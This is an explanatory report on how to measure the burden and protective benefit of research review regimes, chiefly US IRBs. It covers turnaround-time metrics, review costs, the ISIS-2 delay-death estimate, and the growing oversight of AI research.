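# Measuring the burden and protective benefit of a research review regime

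## What a research review regime does and what can be measured

A research review regime is the set of rules, boards and procedures under which someone must examine a research project before it begins or continues. The review body is the board, committee or office that examines the project and decides whether it may proceed. Most knowledge of these regimes comes from the review of research on human participants. In the United States, the review body for this research is called an institutional review board, or IRB; many other countries call it a research ethics committee. The United States has about 2,300 IRBs, most of them at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

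Whether a research review regime is worth having depends on how much burden it imposes and how much harm it prevents. Evidence of the burden includes invoices, dates and researchers' complaints. There is almost no evidence of prevented harm, and researchers have rarely tried to measure it.

Congress created the US system of research review after the Tuskegee syphilis study. In 1932 the Public Health Service began to record the natural course of syphilis in hundreds of African American men. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but researchers did not offer it to the men with syphilis until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. The National Research Act of 1974 then required institutions seeking federal health-research money to set up review boards. Twenty federal departments and agencies now follow a shared regulation, the Common Rule, which appears in eCFR's *Protection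 of Human Subjects*. To approve a study, a board must find that it keeps risks to participants low and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. The board must also find that the researcher selects participants fairly, obtains informed consent and, where appropriate, protects privacy and monitors the data for safety.

### One project's path through an IRB

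Suppose a university psychologist with a federal grant wants 300 adults to talk with a chatbot and rate their mood before and after. She writes a protocol describing whom she will recruit, what will happen to them and what she will do with the data, and sends it to the IRB office with her consent form and questionnaire. Staff check that the file is complete and that the Common Rule covers the project. The rule covers systematic work meant to produce generalizable knowledge if the researcher interacts with living people or uses their identifiable private information. It does not cover journalism or oral history.

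The office then picks a route based on the details of the design. If the participants only solve puzzles with the chatbot, agree to this beforehand, and the psychologist records nothing that identifies them, the study is probably exempt. One of the Common Rule's eight exempt categories covers "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless and painless, and which the researcher has no reason to think participants will find offensive or embarrassing. GAO notes that federal guidance leaves the decision about exemption to someone who knows the regulations well and advises against letting the researcher make it.

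If the participants discuss private worries instead, the study may still qualify for expedited review. It must involve no more than minimal risk and fit the categories that the health department publishes. The rule defines minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine medical or psychological examinations. The board's chair, or one or more experienced members the chair picks, reviews the study without a meeting. An expedited reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes but cannot reject it.

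If she recruits people in treatment for severe depression, the study probably poses more than minimal risk, and the full board reviews the protocol. An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. More than half of the members must attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote to approve the protocol.

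The board can approve, disapprove, or require modifications, which are changes it demands before it will approve a project. Here it might ask her to have a clinician read the transcripts every day and to screen out people at risk of suicide. She rewrites the protocol and sends it back. Turnaround time is the number of days from submission to final decision. It is useful to separate the days with the review body from the days with the researcher, because if the psychologist takes three weeks to return the file, that delay doesn't reflect the board's speed. If the board disapproves, it must give its reasons in writing and let her respond.

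After approval, the psychologist must get the board's permission before changing the study, unless she has to act at once to remove a hazard, and she must report unanticipated problems that put people at risk. The board re-examines a full-board study at least once a year until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains. Expedited studies usually do not need this yearly review unless they are regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has its own rules. The board can suspend or end its approval if a study departs from the agreed terms or causes unexpected serious harm. The institution keeps the protocols, the correspondence, the minutes with their votes and reasons, and any reports of injuries. An evaluator could learn a good deal from these records, but the Common Rule does not require anyone to compile statistics from them.

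### Four kinds of measure

Inputs are the resources that go into a regime, such as staff. The federal office that oversees IRBs in health-department research had about 21 staff when GAO examined it, with three or four in its compliance division. Process measures, such as turnaround time and the completeness of paperwork, describe how the work proceeds. The most common faults in FDA's warning letters and restrictions on IRBs between 2010 and 2021 were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.

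Decision measures count approvals, changes and rejections. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 13 papers to ethics advisers in 2020 and rejected four of them. Outcome measures record what happens to people, such as injuries per thousand participants.

Only outcomes measure protection directly. Staff numbers, speed and rejection rates are proxy measures, which are easy to count but informative only once someone has shown that they vary with harm. An IRB with ample staff that replies within two weeks and requires modifications to nine protocols in ten may still spend its time on the wording of consent forms and miss a dangerous dose. A board that approves everything may be careless, or local researchers may know its standards so well that they fix their designs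 before they submit.

Outcomes need a comparison too. If two people in a thousand come to harm in reviewed studies, we cannot tell from that figure alone whether the board prevented twenty injuries or none. The protective benefit of a regime is the harm it prevents. Estimating it requires the counterfactual, what would have happened to the same projects without review, which nobody observes directly. According to a University of Pennsylvania page about AEREO, a consortium that works on measures of IRB quality, research on IRBs is so one-sided partly because investigators can document harms that occur far more easily than harms that a board prevented.

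It is also easy to overestimate how much harm research would cause without IRBs. Research would still have sponsors with money and reputations at stake, institutions with their own rules, and investigators who mostly do not want to hurt anyone. The baseline harm rate, the share of projects that would cause a defined harm if nobody reviewed them, should therefore assume that these other safeguards stay in place. Otherwise, the evaluation will credit the board with preventing harm that the other safeguards would have prevented anyway.

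The burden of a regime consists of review days, staff and researcher hours, fees, and the research that the regime delays, weakens or prevents. It includes abandoned research, meaning projects that researchers withdraw during review, drop afterwards, or never submit because of the regime. Projects that were never submitted leave no file, so this part of the burden is nearly as hard to observe as the protective benefit.

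### Review as a test

Like a medical screening test, a review body tries to pick out a few dangerous projects from many acceptable ones, and it can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Review body stops the project or requires changes | Review body passes the project |
|---|---|---|
| **Project is dangerous** | Dangerous project stopped or made safe: harm prevented | Dangerous project passed: harm can follow |
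| **Project is safe** | Safe project obstructed: a false alarm | Safe project passed: the only cost is the review itself |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous projects that the review body stops or makes safe, and it is calculated from the top row alone. A dangerous project that the body alters without removing the danger counts as passed. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable projects that the body rejects or changes needlessly.

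Suppose a body reviews 1,000 projects, ten of which are dangerous, a baseline harm rate of 1%. It stops or repairs seven of the ten, a sensitivity of 70%, and needlessly changes or rejects 99 of the 990 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Of its 106 interventions, only seven, or under 7%, protected anybody. A body that chose 106 projects by lottery would catch about one dangerous project, but an outsider could not tell the two bodies apart from their decision statistics alone, because both would report the same number of interventions.

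The protective benefit here is the harm that those seven projects would have done. In general, it is the number of projects times the baseline harm rate, times sensitivity, times the average harm a dangerous project causes. The baseline harm rate matters as much as the reviewers' skill. If only one project in 10,000 were dangerous, reviewers with the same sensitivity would stop one dangerous project in roughly every 14,000 they read, and the burden per project would barely change. Much of the disagreement over whether IRBs are worth their burden is about the baseline harm rate.

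The table ignores degrees of danger, though a required change may remove only part of a risk. It also starts at submission, so it leaves out the safe studies that researchers abandoned to avoid the paperwork and the reckless ones they never proposed because they knew the board would refuse. The biggest problem is that nobody knows for certain which row a real project belongs in, and stopping a project removes the chance to find out. Evaluators can get around this by submitting a mock protocol, an invented project with known flaws, to see whether reviewers find them.

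### Who reviews AI research

Some AI research goes through IRBs. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) used a language model to read every paper from recent meetings of NeurIPS and AAAI, another large AI conference, and found that about 9% collected original data from people. Roughly a quarter of those reported independent ethical review (54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI). The true share could be higher, because authors may obtain a review and not mention it. The Common Rule covers only research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate, so a company that studies its own chatbot users with its own money can fall outside it.

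Other bodies now operate in this gap. University panels, such as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, read research proposals for risks to society at large. Conference ethics reviewers examine papers submitted for publication. Developers' internal safety boards advise or decide on whether work on a model should go ahead or whether to release it. Outside evaluators test models that developers give them. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have voluntarily submitted models to a centre in the US Commerce Department. That centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

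Timing limits what each kind of review can protect against. Prunkl and colleagues point out that IRBs step in early but focus on the effects of the research process itself, while the NeurIPS requirement covered broad social consequences but applied only after the work was complete. At that stage a conference can keep a paper out of its proceedings, but the experiment has already been done.

As of the start of December 2026, no public body in the United States has to approve AI research as such before it begins. Federal policy rests on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that opens by refusing to burden the industry with regulation. The order also disclaims any authority to create licences, preclearance or permits for developing or distributing models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation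 While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law comes closest to overseeing research inside companies. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in the internal use of their models, every three months by default. They do not need the state's permission to proceed.

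The government has intervened much more forcefully over model releases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 model, with 90 minutes to comply (Mondaq, *License To Model*, 2026). Later that month Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, described OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as waiting for government approval. "De facto" licensing is a fair description, but it applied to models that developers had already built. It is also hard to assess from outside, because in October the government had still not published its framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered.

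Congress may still regulate AI at the research stage. The Ban Superintelligence Act, which has not passed, would require laboratories to get a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before they work on "advanced" AI (Wilkins 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear.

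The harms that AI reviewers worry about also differ from those that IRBs were built to prevent. Participants in a drug trial are listed and can be followed up, so an evaluator can calculate injuries per person enrolled. AI research can hurt people who never took part and so appear on no enrolment list. California's reporting law, for example, covers the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and a loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury. The Common Rule directs IRBs to leave such effects aside, since under the eCFR text a board should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that a study produces. The counterfactual is also harder to estimate, because the harm may depend on what a stranger does with a published method, and because another laboratory may run a project that a review body stopped.

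A few of these harms could be very large, and large harms are, one hopes, rare. When harms are rare, a review body's record is a poor guide to how well it prevents them, though it is the most natural thing to judge it by. Suppose one AI project in 10,000 would cause a disaster without review, and a body reviews 500 projects a year. Over ten years, it would receive an average of 0.5 such projects. If its members approved every project unread, there would still be about a 61% chance that no approved project caused a disaster.

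## Turnaround time and the cost of delay

Time is the burden of review that institutions record best, and many IRB offices publish turnaround times every quarter. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, warns that comparing these figures across boards can mislead, because IRBs have no accepted standard for when to start and stop the clock. Two boards that handle the same study identically can report turnaround times that differ several-fold.

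### What starts and stops the clock

Suppose the psychologist with the chatbot study begins drafting her protocol on day 0 and submits it on day 20. On day 22 the IRB office tells her the questionnaire is missing, and she sends it on day 27. The university's information security committee then spends two weeks on her data plan, so the IRB starts its own review on day 41. On day 55 the board asks for modifications. She returns the revised protocol on day 76 and gets approval on day 83. The clinic that will refer patients signs its contract with the university on day 111, and she can't recruit anyone until then.

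| Clock | Days |
|---|---|
| First draft to permission to begin | 111 |
| Submission to approval | 63 |
| Complete submission to approval | 56 |
| Start of IRB review to approval | 42 |
| Submission to approval, minus days with the researcher | 37 |
| Submission to the board's first response | 35 |
| Days with the IRB alone | 23 |

Stanford's *IRB Turnaround Times & Customer Satisfaction* (2026) counts every calendar day from submission to approval, so by its measure her study took 63 days. Washington University in St. Louis (WashU, 2026) starts counting when IRB review begins, which under its policy happens only after other committees have finished, so it would report 42 days. The University of Auckland (2026) publishes the time from submission to the first review outcome for its health research committee, which would be 35 days here.

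The 23 days are the right figure for judging how quickly the IRB office works, and the 111 days matter to a sponsor with money waiting, but neither measures the burden of the regime. The 111 days include work the psychologist would have done even if no IRB existed, such as writing some kind of protocol and signing a contract with the clinic. The 23 days leave out the three weeks she spent on changes that the board demanded. She could have worked faster, but without the board she would not have been revising at all. No formula divides those weeks fairly between her and the board, so an office should publish both the total and the split.

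Some ways of measuring turnaround also let an office look faster without becoming faster. If days spent waiting for the researcher don't count, a reviewer can stop the clock repeatedly by sending back one trivial question a week. If the clock starts at a complete submission, an office can take days off its record by treating applications as incomplete over minor omissions. Rosenfeld notes that even commercial boards differ, with some starting the clock when the application arrives, some when staff judge it complete, and some when a board member confirms that it is.

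Measured turnaround time can be weeks longer depending on where the measurement ends, because researchers often need more than the board's approval to begin a study. Fontanesi, Magit and colleagues (2018), in *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board*, found that at the University of California San Diego, reviews by other committees added a median of 36 days between the board's approval and the release of the consent form. Nobody can enrol until the university releases that form.

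The UK publishes figures on delays before and after approval. In "combined review", an ethics committee and the medicines regulator examine a drug trial together. According to *UK Clinical Research Delivery key performance indicators* (2026), 99% of applications for combined review in February 2026 received approval within the limit, which is 60 days for most trials. But in September 2025, the latest month with data, only 58% of studies opened to recruitment within 60 days of their approval letter, against a target of 90%. Much of the delay after approval probably comes from contracts and hospital preparations, which an ethics committee doesn't control.

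### Medians, upper percentiles and missing projects

Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) is one of the more informative reports that an IRB office publishes. It separates the three review routes and splits the days between the IRB and the researcher. These are the medical campus's figures for new submissions that reached approval or disapproval in the third quarter of 2026, with ranges in brackets:

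| Route | Reviews | Median days to decision | 75th percentile | Median days with IRB | Median days with researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 9 | 22 (1–109) | 41 | 21 (1–56) | 1 (0–53) |
| Expedited | 32 | 5 (0–108) | 11 | 5 (0–40) | 0 (0–101) |
| Exempt | 81 | 7 (0–50) | 17 | 7 (0–50) | 0 (0–0) |

The nine full-board studies had a median turnaround of 22 days and a 75th percentile of about 41 days. The two slowest took 41 days or more, one of them 109 days. A researcher who plans her start date around the median has roughly an even chance of missing it. If she allows 41 days, the chance falls to about one in four.

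The ranges show that researchers accounted for much of the longest delays, which anyone who saw only the maximum totals would probably blame on the IRB. The longest stay with the IRB was 56 days and the longest with a researcher was 53. These add up to 109 days, the slowest study's total, so both must belong to that study, and the researcher's side accounts for almost half of its delay. The slowest expedited study took 108 days, and no expedited study spent more than 40 days with the IRB, so the researcher had it for at least 68.

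Separate figures for each route matter because 81 of the 122 submissions were exempt studies. A single median would mostly describe those studies and reveal almost nothing about the nine that went to the full board. It would also change with the mix of studies, even if each route's turnaround time stayed the same. The separate figures also show that exempt studies had a median turnaround two days longer than expedited ones, which is odd because exempt studies are the least risky group.

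Nine reviews can give only a rough estimate of the median turnaround time. If they were a random sample from a stable process, there is about a 96% chance that the process's true median lies between the second-fastest and second-slowest of them, which could be weeks apart. The problem is worse in monthly figures. In Virginia Commonwealth University's *HRPP Metrics for January* (2026), the full-board median falls from 41 days in February to 31.5 in March, but the February figure is based on four submissions and the March figure on two. The chart shows zero days for January because there were no submissions that month. An office with so few full-board studies would do better to pool a year of them and print the number of studies beside each median.

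Boston University's table also leaves out every project without a final decision. Suppose an office receives nine studies that would take 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 days. The median is 30 days, which suits review times better than the average of 58 because a few long reviews pull the average up. If the sponsors of the three slowest studies withdraw on day 80 because of the delay, the median of the remaining six is 22.5 days. The median falls even though the office works no faster, because the studies with the longest waits are no longer counted.

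Delay can cause studies to miss their deadlines and be withdrawn. In San Diego, Fontanesi and colleagues found that withdrawn IRB applications rose from nine in 2013 to 43 in 2014, and withdrawn contracts rose from 23 to 68. They attributed the increases largely to commercial studies whose deadlines had passed.

Pending projects have little effect on the median turnaround time while submissions arrive steadily, because a slow project enters the figures in the quarter the board decides it. They distort the median when the queue is changing. If submissions are rising, the median comes out too low because the board has already decided the quick projects from recent weeks while the slow ones are still waiting. If a board clears an old backlog, its median rises in the quarter in which it caught up. The problem is worst for a new board, which three months after opening cannot have recorded any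 review longer than three months.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty in survival studies, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. They keep those patients in the analysis and count each as having survived at least that long. An IRB office can do something similar by tracking submissions from the day they arrive and reporting the share approved within 30, 60 and 90 days. Pending and withdrawn projects stay in the denominator. In the example above, the share approved within 60 days is six out of nine, whether the other three sponsors wait or withdraw.

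Satisfaction surveys also miss researchers who give up partway through review. Boston University surveys investigators once a new study receives its determination, and in 91% of responses for the first half of 2026, investigators agreed that the review time was acceptable. Stanford includes its survey link in the email that follows approval.

### Published figures side by side

The best-known American turnaround averages come from a RAND Corporation survey by Berry, Khodyakov and colleagues (2019), *Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics*. GAO cites these averages, which cover 263 government, hospital and university boards, and adds what a handful of boards told its own staff. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) gives official figures for New South Wales, Australia. The UK's research regulator, the Health Research Authority, publishes two quite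 different medians, one in *HRA and HCRW Approval* (2026) and the other in *UK clinical trials reach 150 day set-up milestone*.

| Source | What it covers | Clock | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University | Full board, third quarter of 2026 | Submission to decision | Median 22 |
| WashU | Full board, 2025 | Start of IRB review to approval | Median 40 |
| Berry and colleagues | Full board, 2017–2018 | Submission to final approval | Average 25 (government) to 44 (university) |
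| GAO | Two independent and two affiliated boards | Submission to final approval | About 3 weeks and about 18 weeks |
| Hunter | New South Wales committees, 2012 | Total time in review | Average 77 (45 with committee, 32 with researchers) |
| Health Research Authority | Ethics committee part of combined review, 2025 | Time until the committee shares its outcome | Median 29 |
| Health Research Authority | Full approval, January–March 2026 | Time to approval | Median 78 (commercial), 71 (non-commercial) |

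WashU starts counting later than Boston University does, so it would report a shorter turnaround for the same study. Yet its full-board median is 18 days longer, and its expedited median is 8 days compared with Boston's 5. The different starting points can't explain this gap and probably make it look smaller than it is. However, nine Boston studies are weak evidence, and the two universities may review different kinds of work.

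WashU tells researchers who must promise a funder an approval date to add the other committees' review time to its own median. For example, 14 days of prior review plus 40 days with the full board makes 54 days. This is a reasonable middle estimate, but about half of full-board reviews take longer than the median, so a researcher who must not be late would want upper percentiles for both stages.

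The RAND figures are averages, and long reviews pull averages up. A university board with an average of 44 days could easily have a median near 30, so comparing 44 with Boston University's 22 doesn't show that Boston is twice as fast.

GAO found the largest difference in the table, between independent boards, which have no tie to the institutions that do the research, and boards affiliated with those institutions. This is also the least reliable comparison, because it rests on only four boards. The 18 weeks for the two affiliated boards is nearly three times the university average in the RAND survey, so these two were either unusually slow or counting something different. It is still plausible that affiliated boards are slower. GAO's interviewees said that independent boards meet weekly or more often and can pay their members and staff, while affiliated boards rely largely on unpaid faculty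 and clinicians with other jobs. According to some of the literature GAO reviewed, university boards can also drift into improving a study's design, and universities may send protocols to a scientific committee as well.

The two kinds of board have also tended to review different studies. According to Rosenfeld, independent boards developed by reviewing routine industry trials whose risks were already well understood. Hospitals adjust their reported death rates for how ill their patients were, but IRBs have no equivalent measure of a protocol's complexity, so comparing raw turnaround times penalises the board that takes the difficult studies.

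The two British medians differ mainly because they cover different processes. The 29-day median covers the ethics committee's part of combined review, in which committees gave final opinions on 837 applications in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025*. The 78-day median is for full approval of commercial studies, which covers more than the ethics review and includes other kinds of study. The authority's 60-day target applies to the committee and runs from receipt of a valid application (*Research Ethics Committee review*, 2026). The ethics committees gave a final opinion on every drug trial in England within 60 days, according to the authority's *Performance report* (2026). That is compatible with the 78-day median, but a minister or journalist would give quite a different impression of the system depending on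 which figure they quoted.

### What slows a review down

Fontanesi and colleagues looked for the causes of delay in San Diego's records of 8,200 IRB applications from 2013 to 2016, 4,200 analyses of who should pay for patients' care during a study, and 350 research contracts. The median time to approval was 75 days in 2013 and 86 in 2016, with a long tail of very slow studies.

The number of other committees that had to examine a study was strongly associated with its approval time. Studies that went to the scientific review, biosafety or radiation safety committees had medians of 116 to 120 days. Some of that association must come from the studies themselves, since a trial that involves radiation is harder to assess whoever reviews it. But San Diego's large multisite trials went through a median of three such reviews, compared with 0.9 at other University of California campuses under the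 same university policy. This suggests San Diego did not need all of them.

Staffing is a less convincing explanation for the delay than the study suggests. New applications per full-time employee rose from 69 to 72, while the median time staff took for their part of the review rose from 13 days to 25. A 4% rise in workload seems too small to nearly double that time. It could if the office was already working at its limit, because a few more applications can then make the queue much longer, but the study doesn't show that this happened.

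Researchers' mistakes also caused delay. Studies that only observed people or used old records took longer to approve than clinical trials, despite their lower risk. Focus groups showed that researchers did not understand the requirements for such studies, and they often asked for an exemption or expedited review when the study needed the full board. In 63% of these applications, researchers had marked the study as a clinical trial.

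One committee took a median of 53 days to review large commercial trials, significantly longer than the others. It was repeating the scientific review of protocols that the FDA had already examined and that the university had no power to change. After the university gave the committee's leaders more training and showed them each committee's performance figures, its times matched the others'. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a delay was avoidable, because the university intervened with one committee and could compare it with the rest.

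Researchers also blamed the IRB for delays caused by contracts. The university could not release a consent form until the contract settled who would pay if a participant got hurt. The outside firms that negotiated for sponsors varied widely in speed, although they all dealt with the same university office.

Fontanesi and colleagues then trained an algorithm on the earlier applications to predict which studies would be exceptionally slow. On 3,828 protocols from 2015 and 2016, it identified 88% of the studies that were exceptionally slow at the staff stage and 93% of those that were exceptionally slow in committee. Typical predictors of delay were a junior researcher, no funding, participants from vulnerable groups, or a design by the researcher rather than a company. An office could use such predictions to help these studies early. Fontanesi and colleagues add that faster review isn't always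 better, since a delay may give a researcher time to fix a weak design.

### From delay to deaths

A late start matters most when the research would save lives. In Australia, Christie and colleagues made the simplest estimate of the lives lost. They started with 36,000 cancer deaths a year and an improvement in survival of about 1% a year, or 360 people. Ethics review of one cancer trial had taken about two months, a sixth of a year, so they attributed 60 deaths a year to the delay. This assumes that the whole improvement comes from research that Australian committees delay, but much of it may come from research abroad or from other causes.

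Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider published a more careful method in 2011, building on an argument by the Oxford epidemiologist Rory Collins and his colleagues. Their example was ISIS-2, a heart attack trial that randomised 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals to streptokinase (a drug that dissolves clots), a month of aspirin, both or neither (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988). The death rates were 8.0% with both drugs and 13.2% with neither, according to Primary Care Notebook.

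American hospitals enrolled an average of 12 patients a month, while British hospitals enrolled 177. In Britain, a doctor could obtain consent by mentioning that the patient would be part of some research. In the United States, patients in the middle of a heart attack had to sign a 1,750-word form. Whitney and Schneider calculated that if the United States had matched the British figure of 177 a month, the trial would have finished eight months earlier. The cost of those eight months, in the form that Hunter prints, is:

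19,633 patients a month × 5.6% mortality reduction × 8 months × 75% uptake = 6,538 lives

The patient figure is based on the 760,000 Americans hospitalised with heart attacks in 1987, about 31% of whom would have been eligible for the treatment. Uptake is the share of eligible patients who received it because of the trial. Before the trial was published, fewer than 1% of American cardiologists used clot-dissolving drugs. By 1998, 76% of eligible patients got them.

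The printed numbers multiply to about 6,597 rather than 6,538 because the mortality reduction was rounded from 5.55% to 5.6%. A larger discrepancy comes from the gap between the two death rates, which was 5.2 percentage points and would give about 6,125 lives. Whitney and Schneider appear to have applied the trial's 42% reduction in the *odds* of death to the 13.2% death *rate*, which slightly overstates the benefit.

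Both errors are small compared with the uncertainty about the length of the delay. Collins assumed six months, but the trial would have finished 20 months sooner if American hospitals had enrolled as many patients per head of population as British ones. Multiplying the low ends of the ranges that Whitney and Schneider discuss for delay, mortality and uptake gives about 3,600 lives lost, and multiplying the high ends gives about 20,500. Undark's *Institutional Ethics Committees Move Too Slowly, Critics Say* attributes an estimate of about 10,000 deaths to Collins, whereas Whitney and Schneider quote him as putting the worldwide deaths from the delay at a few thousand or more.

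Hunter objects that the ISIS-2 figure treats delay caused by an ethical requirement as procedural delay. Whitney and Schneider traced the slow American enrolment to the consent rules, but Hunter argues that researchers ought to obtain informed consent even when no regulation requires it. He concludes that at least some of the delay, and perhaps most of it, came from a legitimate requirement. Whitney later described the ISIS-2 delays as consent-related.

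The trial's enrolment figures show how much the difference between consent rules and review time matters. ISIS-2 enrolled about 511 patients a month worldwide, only 12 of them in the United States. If ordinary IRB review had delayed the start at every American hospital by 22 days, Boston University's median, the trial would have lost about nine patients and made them up in half a day. With the formula's other inputs, a half-day delay means about 14 lives lost. If hospitals in every country had waited 22 days, the trial would have finished 22 days late, with about 590 lives lost. How much review delays a result therefore depends on whether the rest of the project has to wait for it.

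The ISIS-2 estimate is therefore almost no evidence about slow boards, and Hunter is right to separate delay caused by procedure from delay caused by consent. It may still be evidence about the regime, which includes the rules as well as the boards. Hunter concedes that the American consent requirements may have been too strict. If a short conversation is enough for a patient having a heart attack, the extra months came from an excessive rule and count as part of the regime's burden. If the British approach wronged patients, the extra months were needed to treat patients properly, and Whitney and Schneider should not have counted them against regulation. People who agree on every number in the formula could still disagree about which is true.

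Hunter also objects that ISIS-2 was exceptional. Most trials don't find a treatment that cuts deaths dramatically, and he says delaying a trial that finds no benefit causes no deaths. This is a good reason not to multiply 6,538 by the number of trials that boards review. Whitney and Schneider also called ISIS-2 unusual, and the method they proposed for estimating deaths from delay over a whole year avoids this mistake. It calculates the deaths separately for each successful trial, using that trial's own delay, effect and uptake, then adds them up, so unsuccessful trials add nothing. But Hunter goes too far in saying that delaying negative results causes no deaths. If a trial shows that a widely used treatment is harmful, every month of delay means more patients receive it.

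Hunter gives the most weight to the argument that critics count projects when they should count researchers. While a protocol waits for approval, researchers work on other studies, so roughly the same amount of research gets done and roughly as many lives are saved. Suppose a team runs one-year trials back to back, each needing two months of review. If the team can write the next protocol while the current trial is running, it can submit two months early, and no result after the first arrives late. Hunter's argument works for this team. But if each design depends on the previous result, the team can't submit early. It can fill the two months with other work, as Hunter says, but each review still delays the chain of trials by two months, so after six trials it is a year behind.

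Whitney and Schneider observe that boards now want the finished statistical plan and even the wording of newspaper advertisements, so drafting, review and research have to happen one after another within a project. Researchers can still overlap different projects, so delay mainly harms work that follows quickly from a new finding and trials whose staff have nothing else useful to do. Hunter concedes that his argument may fail if regulation changes which kinds of research people do, and that paperwork takes some of their time.

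Hunter also puts the New South Wales average of 77 review days into the formula and gets 2,087 lives, a figure he presents to challenge it. Because his calculation keeps the American patient numbers, the result describes 77 days without the treatment for American patients. Australia has far fewer heart attacks, so its figure would be much smaller even if every other input were right.

The two sides agree that some delay has no benefit. Hunter gives the example of several committees reviewing a single study, which he wants regulators to abolish. Another example is San Diego's repeated scientific review of protocols that nobody could change. Since 2020, according to GAO, most US health-department research involving more than one institution has had to use a single IRB, although some of the experts and boards GAO interviewed said it was unclear how the change would affect the protection of participants.

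## Compliance costs and abandoned research

Besides delaying research, review takes time from the people who write applications, the office staff who check them, and the board members, often unpaid, who read them. Some researchers abandon their projects during the process. Institutions mostly record their own spending, so an estimate based on an IRB office's budget will underestimate the burden.

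### The cost account

The psychologist's chatbot study with patients in treatment for depression would create these costs:

| Cost | Who bears it | Does the IRB office usually record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Office staff | University | Yes |
| Board members' time | Members and their departments | Only where the university pays them |
| Software, space and training | University | Partly, since other budgets may cover some of it |
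| Fees | Her grant or a sponsor | Yes, as income |
| Preparing and revising the protocol | Research team | No |
| Staff waiting for approval | Her grant | No |
| Other people who must check or sign | Clinic and other university offices | No |
| Reading consent forms | Participants | No |

*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* counts the time and effort participants need to understand increasingly complex consent forms as part of the compliance burden. The burden can also fall on many other people. *Research approvals iceberg* describes a "low-key" study in England that needed approval from 89 professionals, few of whom an ethics committee's budget would cover.

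Review fees are easy to count twice, because a college may count the salaries that a fee pays for while the researcher counts the fee itself. Albany Medical College once charged $2,200 per review and $500 for later yearly reviews, according to Relias Media's *Supply and demand*. Fees still matter to the people who pay them. *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines* reports that boards there typically charge between $416 and $1,040, and that some researchers without funding pay this themselves.

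Software has costs beyond its purchase price. One university told the US government that adapting its system to work with outside IRBs would cost over $220,000 and require a new employee at about $73,500 a year with benefits. *Researcher awareness and submission practices to ethics committees in Saudi Arabia* also attributes extra administrative work to badly integrated systems.

The cost of idle staff is harder to estimate because it depends on how much of the wait was wasted. Suppose the psychologist hires an assistant at $200 a day, starting on day 55, when she expects approval, but can't recruit anyone until day 111. Those 56 days cost $11,200 if the assistant has nothing else to do, or $5,600 if half the time goes to other useful work. Half of the wait was for the clinic's contract, so the review accounts for $2,800 of the lower figure.

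### What boards spend

*IRB costs are greater than previous estimates* (2005) reports a 2002 survey of 63 US academic medical centres by Sugarman, Getz and colleagues. Of these centres, 43% did not pay their review board members. To value this unpaid work, the researchers asked who did it and for how long, then applied the average pay of people with similar degrees and experience. The median board cost $741,920 a year, with a range of $171,014 to $4.7 million. Median staff costs were $463,107 and median board members' time was worth $219,349, so a typical centre that ignored members' time would miss roughly 30% of its costs. Space, outside services and equipment added much less.

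Staff spent 27% of their time reviewing protocols and 29% on general administration. The rest included compliance checks, training and reports of injuries. The estimated cost per review therefore depends on how much of this other work the analyst assigns to each review. Some of the other work was temporary, such as the 7% of staff time spent on a new medical privacy law that was about to take effect.

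Boards that do more reviews spend less on each one. Todd Wagner, a health economist, and his colleagues surveyed 81 IRBs at Veterans Administration hospitals and their affiliates. They divided each board's yearly cost by its number of "actions", meaning reviews of any kind. Small boards, with up to 151 actions a year, spent $2,781 per action. Medium boards spent $416, and large ones, with more than 1,637 actions, spent $187. *Research tries to get a handle on IRB costs and variability* (2006) reports that costs also varied widely among the 22 small boards. Wagner suggested that institutions whose boards handle fewer than about 100 actions a year consider sharing a larger neighbour's board.

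Margaret Byrne and her colleagues (2006) compared medical centres as part of the same research consortium as Sugarman's survey. At some boards, staff spent a third as much time reviewing protocols as members did, while at others they spent 12 times as much. Members at high-volume centres spent about a third less time on each protocol than members at low-volume ones, and may have been either more efficient or rushing. Byrne said the data could not settle which, because a board can review well or badly whatever it costs to run.

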